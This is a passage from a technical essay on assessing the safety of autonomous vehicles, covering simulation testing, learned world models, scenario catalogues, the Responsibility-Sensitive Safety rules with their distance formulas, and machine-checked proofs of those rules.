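Several of the same researchers have since worked on making the virtual drivers crash the way people do. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave each virtual driver a small probability of ignoring one of the six nearest road users for a while, which can make it merge badly or run a red light. They tuned the probabilities of different errors until the mix of simulated crashes resembled the mix in crash records. In *Controllable Risk Scenario Generation from Human Crash Data for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a similar aim and modelled risky road users on data from human crashes.

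*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports that virtual drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 for real drivers in Michigan. The tuning was meant to bring the two rates together, so the match is less impressive than it looks. In the same study, Liu and colleagues then ran the driving system Autoware through about 3,500 laps of a simulated town and estimated that it would crash three times per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate.

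*TeraSim* (2025), named after the simulator, had earlier estimated Autoware's crash rate at about 2,000 times the human rate. Autoware crashed more often in that test, but more than half of the difference between the two estimates comes from the human benchmark, which was then 1.86 crashes per million miles. The choice of benchmark also affected the comparison for Waymo.

The laps also uncovered faults that nobody had been looking for, and these findings hold even if the estimated crash rate is inaccurate. Autoware got stuck on one small roundabout when an entering car edged into its path at a particular relative position. Its developers fixed the fault after Liu and colleagues reported it. Autoware also stopped at a green light for a crossing car facing a red light, because its prediction software did not factor in traffic lights.

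### Whether a simulator stays valid for new software

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rejected simulation as evidence of safety in 2017, arguing that validating a simulator is as hard as validating the driving policy, the software's way of choosing actions. Their argument still applies. Suppose testers find that, for one policy, the simulated and real crash probabilities differ by less than one in a billion. The developer then switches to a new policy, which has a one in 100 million probability of doing something odd that confuses human drivers and leads to a crash. Nobody has built that reaction into the simulator, so it misses these crashes. Its error is now ten times the one-in-a-billion limit, even though the comparison was sound for the old policy.

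Liu and colleagues' simulator has this gap. It reproduces the rate at which human drivers crash among other human drivers, but Autoware stops at green lights and gets stuck on roundabouts, and records of human crashes contain little about how people react to a car that behaves this way. Feng and colleagues tried a second driving model in their test traffic and again got accurate estimates. But they judged accuracy against normal traffic in the same simulator, so they showed that their accelerated testing works for a new policy without showing that the virtual drivers react to it realistically.

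The argument shows that a simulator needs checking again for each new policy, not that simulation is useless. How much checking it needs depends on what the developer wants to claim. If the probabilities are per hour of driving, the odd action happens once in 100 million hours, and Waymo's fleet at its 2026 pace would take about 15 years to do it once. Nobody can compare a simulator with real driving that closely, so simulation can't establish a rate of one death per billion hours. The RSS paper puts the rate for human drivers at one death per million hours. A company that claims only to match that rate can tolerate an error of one in 100 million, because that is only 1% of it. An odd action common enough to threaten the company's claim would turn up on real roads in about two months.

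The earlier comparison still provides some evidence for situations that both the old and new policies get into. Where the new policy does something new, such as stopping where the old one never did, the simulator needs new data on how people react.

A failure in simulation needs less validation than a pass, because testers can try to reproduce it. Fremont, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia (2021), in *Safety in Autonomous Driving*, describe more than 1,000 simulated tests with a pedestrian who hesitates while crossing. The car violated its safety requirements in several dozen of them. The testers re-created some of the tests on a track with a real car and a robotic dummy. The car drove unsafely in several runs and hit the dummy in one, but its path differed significantly from the simulated path. The simulation was accurate enough to locate the faults, but estimating a crash rate requires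 greater accuracy.

### Learned world models

Liu and colleagues gave Autoware the true positions of everything around it instead of camera images. An end-to-end controller needs images, and one way to supply them is a *learned world model*, a neural network that predicts what happens next on the road, in this case by generating video. (It is unrelated to the world model of a proof.) Driving software can also plan with such a network by generating the likely results of several actions and picking the best action.

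These networks learn from recorded driving, which contains few crashes. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), a November study from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, points out that even when a dangerous moment occurs in the recordings, the driver nearly always gets out of it. The researchers call this survivorship bias. A network trained on these recordings therefore learns that danger is followed by safety.

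Researchers tested two existing models, Vista and GEM, on 100 dashcam recordings of crashes. Each model received one picture from shortly before the crash and the path the filming car actually took, and had to generate the rest of the video. Even when the picture came from half a second before impact, both models usually generated a video with no crash. In one of Vista's videos a crossing van vanished, and in one of GEM's the car ahead accelerated away. The researchers then trained a corrected model on roughly equal amounts of routine driving and footage from accident videos. During training, they gave extra weight to errors in the parts of the picture that showed other road users.

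For a test on new data, a person drove a research van slowly towards a pedestrian dummy on a wheeled cart, in dry and snowy conditions. In some runs the dummy came out from behind a parked vehicle. At ten moments in each of six runs, the researchers used Vista and the corrected model to generate videos of the van carrying on and of it braking. They scored the videos by the same formula and compared the higher-scoring action with what the driver had done.

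| | Vista | GEM | Corrected model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real crashes reproduced, from half a second before impact | 9% | 12% | 86% |
| False crashes in safe dashcam clips | 2% | 2% | 8% |
| Right action before the dummy crossed | 100% | not tested | 90% |
| Right action while it crossed | 30% | not tested | 100% |

While the dummy was crossing, Vista often generated video in which the dummy stayed a constant distance from the van as the van moved forward, so driving on looked harmless. The corrected model made only three mistakes, each time braking slightly too early. The test included only six runs with a dummy, and neither model controlled the van. But the difference between them is large, and Vista failed in the same way as it had on the crash recordings.

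The correction makes the model better at comparing actions, but testers still can't use it to measure crash rates. The corrected model generated a crash in four of 50 safe dashcam clips, each 25 frames long, while real drivers crash about three times in a million miles. Importance sampling could correct for this only if testers knew how probable each generated scene was in real traffic and in the model, and a video generator doesn't readily provide either number.

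### Why a planner finds the model's errors

An error in a learned world model does more harm when software searches the model for the best action. Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, another November paper, show why. Let *J*(*a*) be the score that the model predicts for action *a*, *J*\*(*a*) the score that the action would really get, and *e*(*a*) = *J*(*a*) − *J*\*(*a*) the model's error. The planner picks the action *c* with the highest predicted score, while the action that is really best is *b*. Since the planner picked *c*, *J*(*c*) is at least *J*(*b*). Writing each predicted score as the true score plus the error gives:

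*J*\*(*b*) − *J*\*(*c*) ≤ *e*(*c*) − *e*(*b*)

The left side is the loss from picking *c* instead of *b*, which is never negative. If the model's error for any fixed action averages zero, then *e*(*b*) averages zero too, and the average of *e*(*c*) is at least as large as the average loss. So even a model with no bias about any single action will, on average, overrate the action the planner picks, or at best rate it correctly.

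For example, a model might score each of two equally good actions one point too high or one point too low, independently and with equal chance. At least one is overrated three times in four, and the planner then picks an overrated one. The score of its choice is therefore half a point too high on average. More options make an overrated one more likely, and the SAFER planner compares 135 in each round of its search.

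The errors tend to be largest in situations with little training data, such as when the car brakes much later than a competent driver would. If the data have survivorship bias, these errors also tend to make outcomes look safer than they would be.

Qu and colleagues supplied the missing failures on purpose. In simulation, they let half-trained controllers drive until something went wrong, and they scripted episodes in which the car kept its throttle open when it should have braked. An expert program labelled every moment with the right action. Because hard braking and danger occur together in the data, a network can learn that braking makes a crash more likely. To counter this, they penalised the network whenever it rated a manoeuvre as riskier after they had added braking to it. The planner completed 95% of its test routes on average in the CARLA simulator, more than any method they compared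 it with, though it worked from a perfect overhead view of the traffic instead of camera images.

The same inequality applies when a developer tries many versions of a controller and keeps the one with the best simulator score. That version will probably perform worse than its score suggests, perhaps because it exploits an error in the simulator. This strengthens the argument of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, because a new driving policy is not a random change. It is also a good reason to test a controller in a different simulator from the one used to train or select it.

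### Scenario catalogues and the missing coverage criterion

Testers can also list the situations that a car must handle and try each one. Liu and colleagues did this for 14 skills. When another car cuts in, each test is defined by the gap and the difference in speed as that car starts to move over. They took realistic values from 11,701 recorded cut-ins, left out cases that were trivial or where a crash was unavoidable, and chose 36 tests, with more of them in situations where the tested car would have to brake hard. The driving software Autoware passed all 36 of these tests, but it passed only six of the 14 skills. In the pedestrian tests, it hit the pedestrian in 79% of cases without a crosswalk and in none with one.

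Such tests cost little to run, outsiders can run them without access to the software, and a failure points to a missing skill. Passes are harder to interpret. A Tesla running the company's Full Self-Driving software passed all ten track tests that Liu and colleagues gave it, five with a turning car and five with a child dummy. Even if the tests had been a random sample of such encounters, ten passes would rule out only failure rates above 26%, at 95% confidence. Liu and colleagues ran the tests to show that the method works on a real car, not to certify the Tesla.

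Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist who shared the 2007 Turing Award, argues in an October interview for the Chinese business outlet Yicai (Xiao, 2026, *对话图灵奖得主希发基思*) that testers of self-driving cars have no coverage criterion. In ordinary software engineering, such a criterion defines when testers have tested enough, for example when their tests have run every branch of the program. For cars, he says, it would have to prove that the tests cover all possible dangerous situations. Without it, he sees no scientific basis for calling a robotaxi safe. He also dismissed an American company's claim to have simulated 10 to 11 billion miles without an accident, saying that simulated miles mean nothing unless the company relates them to real driving and states the weather, roads and vehicle set-up. *Simulation-based Validation for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) calls for more modest criteria,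 which would show that a simulation covers a large fraction of the relevant real situations.

Researchers have proposed ways to measure coverage. *Assessing behaviour coverage in a multi-agent system simulation for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) lists coverage of scenarios, situations and requirements. A coverage percentage is informative only if the total is known. Zhou (2025), in *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios*, reports covering 84% of safety-critical scenarios, but he built the scenarios from a Chinese crash database, and nobody knows what share of all dangerous situations they represent. The 14 skills that Liu and colleagues tested correspond to crash types that made up 63% of reported crashes in one Michigan county in 2021, but learned controllers may crash in other ways.

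The best argument for catalogues is that they can have a coverage criterion if one assumes that a car that passes one test will very probably pass similar ones. Liu and colleagues make this assumption, and they count fewer tests as similar when the test is harder. From this they calculate how many tests they need for 95% confidence. In their cut-in example, however, they assume there is no chance of a hidden failure close to a passed test. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call arguments of this kind "weak at best" and warn that developers may tune a car to pass the test. The roundabout fault supports their criticism, since Autoware could have passed tests on either side of the one position that caused the fault.

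Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024) offer a partial answer in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*. They break complicated scenes into simple ones, reasoning that traffic rules depend on a car's immediate surroundings. They then look for the most critical tests, so that passing those implies passing the milder ones. Their tests exposed major defects in four open driving programs, including Autoware. Inferring success on milder tests from success on critical ones is plausible for rule-based software, but a learned controller that copes with the hardest case may still fail an easier one.

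Sifakis is right that nobody can show a catalogue of test situations to be complete, but his conclusion goes too far. Testers who choose the situations need a reason to believe they have chosen enough. A long record of real driving, such as Waymo's crash record, needs no catalogue, because the cars meet situations about as often as they occur on the road, including kinds nobody thought of. His objection does hold for dangers too rare to appear in such a record. Those matter a great deal by his own standard, because in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) he says safety-critical systems must fail no more than about once per 100 million hours.

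Sifakis doesn't reject catalogues either. He told Yicai that he prefers China's approach, in which regulators write rules and test for compliance, to the American one, in which manufacturers publish their own statistics. CaoCao, a Chinese ride-hailing company that he has advised since June, is starting with only the task of picking up and dropping off passengers. Sifakis estimates that driving involves about 15 manoeuvres. He says testers can verify each one separately but must then verify the combinations, which is harder. Fifteen manoeuvres give 3,375 sequences of three, without varying the speeds, gaps or weather.

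## Proofs from a set of traffic rules

A single proof can cover every gap and speed in a situation, while a test checks only one gap at one speed. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), Mobileye's set of formal driving rules, is the best-known attempt to provide such proofs for ordinary traffic. Its proofs assume that the positions and speeds of nearby road users are known.

RSS places no conditions on how the driving software works internally. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) says the method treats each vehicle as a black box and imposes a contract on it. This suits learned controllers as well as less common designs. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026), for example, applies RSS to driving software that runs on computers outside the car.

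### Five rules and three definitions

RSS starts from the duty of care, a principle in the law of negligence under which people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues turn it into five rules:

1. Do not hit anyone from behind.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not insist on your right of way if another road user fails to give it.
4. Be careful where you cannot see well.
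5. Avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another one.

A computer can't check whether a car is being driven "recklessly", so RSS replaces such words with definitions. Two cars, one behind the other, are at a *safe distance* if the rear car could still stop in time after the front car braked as hard as the world model allows. The safe sideways distance is large enough that both cars could briefly veer towards each other, correct themselves, and still have a small margin between them.

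A *dangerous situation* is one in which two cars are closer than the safe distance both lengthwise and sideways. Cars in neighbouring lanes are often level with each other, which is harmless if there is enough room between them sideways.

The *proper response* is what each car must do once a situation becomes dangerous. It depends on which of the two safe distances the cars most recently failed to keep. If a car has come too close to the one ahead, it must brake at a set rate or harder until the distance is safe again, and the front car must not brake harder than the assumed limit. If two cars have drifted too close sideways, both must stop drifting. In each case, the cars have a short response time before they must act.

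### The safe following distance

A rear car is travelling at speed *v* behind a front car at speed *u*. In the worst case that RSS allows, the front car brakes at *B*, the hardest braking in the world model. The rear car accelerates at its maximum rate *a* during its response time *ρ*, then brakes at *b*, the gentlest braking that counts as a proper response, until it stops.

During the response time the rear car travels *vρ* + ½*aρ*² and reaches a speed of *v* + *aρ*. A car that brakes steadily at rate *b* from speed *w* stops after *w*/*b* seconds, at an average speed of *w*/2, so it needs *w*²/(2*b*) to stop. The rear car's braking distance is therefore (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*), and the front car's is *u*²/(2*B*). The rear car stops short of the front car if the gap *d* at the start satisfies:

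*d* > *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*B*)

If the right-hand side is negative, which can happen when the front car is much faster, the formula sets the safe distance to zero.

The formula compares only the places where the two cars stop, so the proof must also rule out a collision before then. It does so by assuming that *b* is smaller than *B*. Once the cars are moving at the same speed, the front car slows down faster, so the gap can only shrink from then on. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped, and the formula keeps it above zero at both moments. If the front car brakes more gently than *B*, or the rear car brakes harder than *b*, the rear car has at least as much room at every moment.

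Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The response time is 0.5 seconds, the rear car accelerates at up to 3 m/s² and brakes at at least 4 m/s², and the front car brakes at up to 8 m/s².

| Part of the formula | Meaning | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| *vρ* | Travel at the starting speed before braking | 10.0 m |
| ½*aρ*² | Extra travel from accelerating | 0.4 m |
| (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) | Rear car's braking distance, from 21.5 m/s | 57.8 m |
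| −*u*²/(2*B*) | Front car's braking distance | −25.0 m |
| Total | Safe distance | 43.2 m |

If the front car instead brakes at 10 m/s², a rate that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use for a car in one of their examples, it stops in 20 metres rather than 25. The rear car then needs a gap of about 48.2 metres, which is 5 metres more than it has, so it hits the stationary front car at √(2 × 4 × 5), or about 6.3 m/s (23 km/h). The theorem is still true, because it applies only to front cars that brake at 8 m/s² or less.

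This crash also required the rear car to be accelerating when the trouble began, and then to brake no harder than it had to. If it had held a steady speed for that half-second, it would have stopped within 60 metres, about 3 metres short of the front car. Violating an assumption removes the guarantee, but it causes a crash only if it also uses up the safety margin in the other assumptions.

### The proof by induction

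The formula covers one episode of braking, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use mathematical induction over time to cover a whole drive. They show that the drive splits into collision-free stretches, each ending at a moment when the situation is not dangerous.

The first stretch ends when the rear car sets off. It hasn't hit anyone while standing still, and the rules forbid it to set off in a dangerous situation.

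For the next step, suppose the situation is not dangerous at the end of some stretch. If it never becomes dangerous again, the cars cannot crash, because they must come closer than the safe distance before they touch. If it does become dangerous, the rear car makes its proper response from that moment. By the formula, it could brake to a stop without reaching the front car. So either the distance becomes safe again before the rear car stops, or the rear car stops and waits until it may set off. Either way, a new stretch ends without a collision, and the same argument applies to the next one.

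Despite its name, mathematical induction is deductive. If the result is proved for the first stretch, and it is also proved that the result carries over from each stretch to the next, then it holds for every stretch, and nobody has to observe any of them. Russell's chicken expected to be fed because it had been fed before, and it had no proof that one day of feeding must lead to another.

The same method works for many cars because RSS treats them in pairs. Each car calculates its limits with respect to each other car separately, then follows the strictest one. The rules must be defined so that these limits don't conflict. If RSS also required a front car to speed up when another car approached fast from behind, the front car might have to accelerate for one neighbour and brake for another.

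### What the theorems cover

The basic theorem is that a car which responds properly never hits the car ahead, as long as the car ahead never brakes harder than *B* and never drives backwards. A broader theorem, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call "utopia", is that no collisions happen if every road user complies.

Neither theorem implies that a compliant car is never hit. A car in the middle lane of a motorway, surrounded by other vehicles, cannot avoid a collision if they close in on it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a car could avoid such positions only by staying in the car park. The many crashes in which another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind are therefore consistent with RSS. The distance rule even permits a car to stop in a live lane for no good reason, provided it brakes within the limit, leaving the driver behind to avoid a collision.

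The RSS proof, often summarised as showing that a compliant car never *causes* a crash, depends partly on how RSS defines responsibility. RSS holds a road user responsible for a crash if that road user failed to respond properly, so a compliant car can't be responsible. The substantial result is that when two road users collide in full view of each other, at least one must have broken the rules. A proof can't establish whether those rules match what a court or a victim would call fault.

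*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) presents the rules as a bargain in which each vehicle acts responsibly towards the others and may assume that they do the same. Hasuo, a computer scientist at Japan's National Institute of Informatics, adds that this could help settle who is liable after a crash, since manufacturers' liability currently has no clear limit.

When another driver misbehaves, the fifth rule requires a compliant car to go beyond the basic response and brake harder or swerve if that would prevent a crash. The car judges this by assuming that the other driver will carry on as before, and it must not break the rules towards anyone else. This should prevent some crashes in practice, but it adds no guarantee, because there may be no safe way to avoid the crash.

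### Junctions, pedestrians and hidden areas

At a junction, one route usually has priority. Cars on that route may drive normally as long as cars on the other route can still stop before entering the priority route. A green light also gives priority, but a driver with a green light must still stop for a car that has got stuck in the junction on a red light, if there is enough room to do so. When two cars meet head-on in one lane, RSS adds their stopping distances together, and the car on the wrong side must brake harder. If both braked at the example's rate of 4 m/s², they would need 136 metres in total.

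Pedestrians also have routes and priorities. For someone standing in a residential street, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume a delay of half a second and a rate of 2 m/s² for both acceleration and braking. The method used for cars shows that the person could move half a metre, so an approaching car must be able to stay out of a circle of that radius around them. For someone running at 10 km/h, they give a distance of roughly 15 metres, though the same assumptions seem to yield only about 5.

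Where there is a pavement, the car may have priority. If a pedestrian is waiting at a red light, a driver with a green light may assume that the pedestrian will stay there, and can pass at normal speed. A pedestrian who steps out while the car still has room to stop is safe, because the car must brake. If the pedestrian steps out later, a car that follows all the rules can still hit them, and it is not responsible under RSS.

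For road users the car can't see, RSS assumes a maximum speed that depends on the place and on who has priority. Without such a limit, the most cautious policy would be to assume that every hidden spot contains a vehicle moving at the worst possible speed. Nobody could then pull out of a side street next to a building, since a hidden car could always be coming fast enough to crash.

The same kind of assumption covers a child hidden behind a parked car. The approaching car may assume that no one will run out faster than a set speed, and a child who does violates the assumption. How much a compliant car slows down beside a row of parked cars therefore depends largely on that speed, which the proof takes as given. A developer could set it to the speed of a running child, but the car would then have to drive very slowly on many ordinary streets.

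The vehicle ahead can also hide an obstacle, such as a stationary car in the same lane. At 30 m/s, a car that brakes at 10 m/s² needs 45 metres to stop, which is a gap of 1.5 seconds even with no reaction time, and many people drive closer than that on motorways. RSS therefore lets a driver assume that the vehicle ahead is keeping a safe distance from whatever is in front of it. If that vehicle swerves aside at the last moment, the driver behind may run into the stationary car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that blame is then unclear, because the driver who crashed was entitled to the assumption and the one who swerved wasn't in the crash.

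### Realistic limits and usable gaps

The proof works for any values of *a*, *b*, *B* and *ρ*, as long as *b* is smaller than *B*. The values determine how often the assumptions fail on real roads and how the car drives.

A higher *B* makes the world model more realistic, because fewer real cars will brake harder than *B*, but it also lengthens the gap. In the example, raising *B* from 8 to 10 m/s² increases the safe distance from 43.2 to 48.2 metres. With no limit, the formula treats the front car as if it were already standing still, and the safe distance becomes 68.2 metres, or 3.4 seconds. If every car is 5 metres long, a lane at this speed can carry about 1,500 cars an hour with the 8 m/s² limit and about 980 with none. Other drivers would also keep moving into such long gaps, and the car would have to brake each time.

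A developer can thus make the world model more complete by having the car keep longer gaps, but only up to a point. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that traffic could not flow normally if cars had to assume no limit on how hard the car in front might brake. They want regulators to set the parameter values, because these determine what drivers may assume about one another. They also suggest different values for ice, snow and wet roads, and for automated cars, which usually react faster than people.

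The rear car's own braking involves a similar choice. If *b* rises from 4 to 6 m/s², the safe distance in the example falls from 43.2 to 23.9 metres. The shorter distance is safe only if the car can brake at 6 m/s² whenever it needs to, including on a wet road with worn tyres.

Because the values describe a worst case, a gap shorter than the RSS distance doesn't mean that a crash is likely. *ScenePilot* (2026) describes the RSS distances as intentionally conservative, appropriate for a guarantee but unhelpful for finding hard tests. It replaces them with distances based on what vehicles can physically do, and looks for situations in which a car could avoid a crash but the tested software doesn't.

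### Slopes, ice and worn brakes

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) is the most detailed examination of whether these values can be known. It came from a project that Intel, then Mobileye's parent company, paid for and took part in. The paper confirms the distance formula for common situations but identifies one that the formula misses. If the rear car has better brakes than the front car, the two can collide partway through braking even though the rear car's calculated stopping point is behind the front car's.

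For example, suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, but the braking rates are swapped, so that the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4 m/s². The front car now needs 50 metres to stop and the rear car needs only 39, so the formula gives a safe distance of zero. But the rear car closes the gap by 0.9 metres while it is reacting and by another 1.5 metres before it slows to the front car's speed, so it needs a gap of at least 2.4 metres. Koopman and colleagues add a second formula for this case, based on the gap when the speeds match, and use the greater of the two distances.

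This doesn't refute the original theorem, whose proof includes the condition that *b* is smaller than *B*, which Hasuo calls crucial. But the condition is easy to break by accident. A developer who wanted shorter gaps might use a lower value of *B* behind a heavily loaded lorry, and the proof might then no longer apply.

Most of the critique is about *b* and *B*, because both depend on more than the car. A car can brake only as hard as its tyres grip the road. On a downhill slope, the tyres press on the road less, and gravity pulls the car forward. A 10% slope reduces both cars' braking by about 1 m/s². If grip limited the cars to 4 and 8 m/s² on the flat, the slope would raise the safe distance in the example from 43 to about 59 metres. In a bend, the tyres use some of their grip to turn the car, which leaves less for braking.

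Nobody can tell the front car's *B* just by looking at the car. Koopman and colleagues note that most vehicles are not designed to brake harder than 1 *g* (9.8 m/s²), but that better brakes or tyres, low tyre pressure or a driver with strong legs can raise the limit. The rear car may brake less hard than expected if its brakes overheat or get wet in a puddle. Even identical cars on the same road may brake differently, because the front car may be on a cleared strip of tarmac while the rear car, a little to the side, is on ice.

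They also list events that would break the assumptions, such as a boulder falling onto the road and stopping the front car, or a lorry spilling a load of slime eels. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' rule for cars moving towards each other does cover one event on the list, a front car sliding backwards down an icy hill.

To show how much the conditions matter, Koopman and colleagues calculated safe distances between two cars travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with a response time of half a second. If the rear car can brake at 0.6 *g* or more and the front car at no more than 1 *g*, the distance is 40.5 metres. If the rear car might brake at only 0.05 *g*, as on ice, and the front car's braking has no upper limit, the distance is 727 metres. Using a single set of worst-case values for all conditions would be safe, but would require an impractically long gap on a dry summer's day.

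Koopman and colleagues reject feeding probabilities into the formula as a solution, because the result would no longer be a proof. They also argue that choosing a "worst case" that is only probably the worst only hides the problem. Instead, they propose dividing the operating domain into many small parts, such as flat dry roads or icy hills, each with its own limits. RSS gives a proof for each part. The car estimates which part it is in from the temperature, the map and other clues, and switches to more cautious limits when needed, for example when it approaches a bridge in near-freezing weather.

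Setting separate limits for small parts of the operating domain moves the uncertainty, as they acknowledge, but the question it leaves is narrower. A developer who uses one set of limits everywhere has to defend them against all the weather and roads in the domain at once. With small parts, the main question is whether the car can detect which one it is in. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' suggestion of different values for wet or icy roads raises the same question, since the car can use the values for ice only if it has detected the ice.

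Hasuo treats freak events differently. His version of the proof explicitly excludes a front car that stops dead because a comet has hit it, on the grounds that nobody would hold the driver behind responsible. That reason suits a theory of blame, but it is weaker in a safety argument, because the people in the rear car are hurt either way. A safety argument can leave out comet strikes because they are so rare, but it has to include cars that brake at 10 m/s², which happens often enough to matter.

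### What computer-checked proofs added

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wrote their proofs for human readers, who can overlook a gap in an argument. A proof assistant is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules of logic. Crisafulli, Taha and Wolff used a proof assistant called Isabelle to rebuild the proof of RSS in *Modeling and Analysing Cyber-Physical Systems in HOL-CSP*. They had to state assumptions that the original leaves partly implicit, including perfect sensors, no confusion between kinds of road user, and cars that stay in their lanes.

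Crisafulli and colleagues found the theorem true but the printed proof faulty. They say the proof assumes that if the front car is ahead at the beginning and end of an interval, and both cars brake throughout, they can't have collided in between. That doesn't follow, because drivers can vary how hard they brake, so the cars' paths could cross twice. The proof also treats a car's reaction time as identical to the interval between its observations of the road.

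The repaired proof shows that the gap always exceeds the difference between the two cars' braking distances, *v*²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*B*), or zero if that is larger. This property is stronger than the absence of a collision and, unlike it, carries over from each short interval to the next, as induction requires. When both cars are travelling at 20 m/s in the example, the difference is 25 metres. At those speeds, the rear car may come closer than 43.2 metres while it is responding to danger, but never as close as 25 metres. The proof takes 700 lines of Isabelle code.

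Extending the proof to any number of cars in a lane took only about 100 more lines, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues were right that this step was straightforward. Sideways movement was much harder. The rules for following assume that nobody reverses, but cars can drift sideways in either direction, and the proof had to distinguish 64 cases.

Crisafulli and colleagues also proved that a shorter distance is safe. The original formula assumes that the rear car may be accelerating as hard as it can, but a car can measure its own acceleration and use that instead. In the 20 m/s example, a car holding a steady speed would need 35 metres instead of 43.2. With their own values, the safe distance at 130 km/h falls from 114 to 89 metres for a response time of one second, but only from 55 to 54 metres for 0.03 seconds. The improvement would therefore help a very fast automated system less than one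 that warns human drivers.

In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) used a different program, KeYmaera X, which is built for reasoning about moving objects, to check the rules for following and for meeting head-on. Their proof of the following rule depends on essentially the same property of braking distances. The central theorem has therefore been confirmed with two different tools, and there is little reason to doubt it. Strauss and Mitsch also translated their model into Python code by steps that preserve the proof, which removes one possible source of error between the rules and the software.

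The computer-checked proof may also help testers. Crisafulli and colleagues turned the cases that their proof must treat separately into four classes of tests, according to which car has the longer braking distance and whether it stops. Within the model, these classes cover every situation in which a following car must brake. This is the kind of coverage criterion that Sifakis finds missing, though only for one manoeuvre. It also relies on the tested software behaving consistently within a class, so Crisafulli and colleagues suggest testing a grid of points in each class. A learned controller would need a fine grid, because nothing in its training makes its behaviour change at the boundaries between the proof's cases.

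None of these computer-checked proofs covers pedestrians, junctions or hidden areas, where the definitions are more intricate and mistakes seem more likely. For example, the original proof that "utopia" still holds when there are hidden areas assumes that another road user is blocking the view, although in one of the paper's own examples a building blocks it. Hasuo points out that each driving situation needs its own rule and proof, and that the number of situations is huge. The proofs don't guarantee safety at moments that no rule covers. They do have an advantage over a catalogue of tests, because a proved rule stays proved when the software changes.

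A proved rule is of little use if the car doesn't follow it. Hasuo considers it hard to prove that a complex controller complies with RSS, partly because such controllers contain learned components. One alternative is to let the learned controller drive only while a proved fallback could still take over safely. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa, 2024) applies this approach to a car that has to change lanes and stop at a chosen point on the hard shoulder. It uses Event-B, a method for building a model in stages and proving that each stage agrees with the one before.

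On the shoulder, the car must always have enough room left to brake gently to a stop at the chosen point. The learned controller may keep driving as long as the car would still have that room two control cycles later, even if it accelerated as hard as it could. Otherwise the fallback takes over, holds the car's speed for a while and then brakes. Kobayashi and colleagues found the switching condition by trying to prove that the switch was safe and seeing what the proof required.

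Their guarantee holds whatever the controller has learned, within the car's physical limits, so nobody has to understand its parameters. But it relies on a world model that is much less realistic than that of RSS in one respect, because it assumes that other cars keep a constant speed. The model also leaves out sensing errors, for which they suggest adding safety margins. The software generated the list of statements to prove, but they had to guide every proof by hand.

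## Proofs about the controller itself

Kobayashi and colleagues proved their switch safe without analysing the network behind it. Proving that a controller itself follows a rule requires describing every decision it can make in a form that a proof can handle. This is possible for a short handwritten program, harder for a neural network that receives a few numbers, and harder still for one that receives images.

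### A logic for programs that move cars

*Differential dynamic logic* is a logic for proving statements about programs that control moving objects. KeYmaera X, the tool that Strauss and Mitsch used to check RSS, works in this logic. The programs combine ordinary software steps with differential equations, which describe how positions and speeds change over time.

| Statement | Meaning |
|---|---|
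| *x* := *e* | Set *x* to the value of *e* |
| *x* := \* | Set *x* to any number at all |
| ?*P* | Continue if *P* is true, otherwise discard this run |
| *x*′ = *v*, *v*′ = *a* & *v* ≥ 0 | Let the car move for any length of time, as long as *v* ≥ 0 |
| *α*; *β* | Run *α*, then *β* |
| *α* ∪ *β* | Run either *α* or *β* |
| *α*\* | Repeat *α* any number of times |

The formula [*α*]*φ* means that *φ* is true after every run of *α* that passes its tests. Letting a variable take any number is useful for describing things the designer doesn't control, such as where the next obstacle appears.

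Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian (2022), in *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic*, applied the logic to a feature that drives a car within its lane at up to 100 km/h. In their design, a nominal controller requests an acceleration, which it may choose by any method. A safety controller either passes the request on or brakes as hard as the car can. A third component reports a critical position, such as a stop line, by which the car must have stopped. The statement to prove is:

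*init* → [(*env*; *ctrl*; *plant*)\*] *guarantee*

Here *init* lists the starting conditions. In each cycle, *env* sets any critical position and any requested acceleration within stated limits, *ctrl* is the safety controller's decision, and *plant* moves the car for at most *T* seconds. The *guarantee* is that a car at or beyond the critical position has zero speed.

The safety controller passes a request on if the remaining distance is at least

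*vT* + ½*AT*² + (*v* + *AT*)²/(2*b*)

where *A* is the largest acceleration the nominal controller may request and *b* is the car's hardest braking. This is the RSS distance behind a front car that is already standing still, with the control cycle *T* in place of the response time.

The loop may repeat forever, so this proof, like the one for RSS, uses induction. It relies on a *loop invariant*, a condition that every cycle preserves. Here the invariant is that the remaining distance is at least *v*²/(2*b*), which means the car can still stop in time. Selvaraj and colleagues used KeYmaera X to carry out the induction and to prove that the invariant implies the guarantee. The implication holds because the remaining distance is zero at the critical position, so *v*²/(2*b*) must be zero too, and the car is standing still.

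They had to find the invariants by hand for five versions of the controller. But each proof covers infinitely many cars, because *A*, *b* and *T* are symbols instead of numbers.

### A wrong formula that looked right

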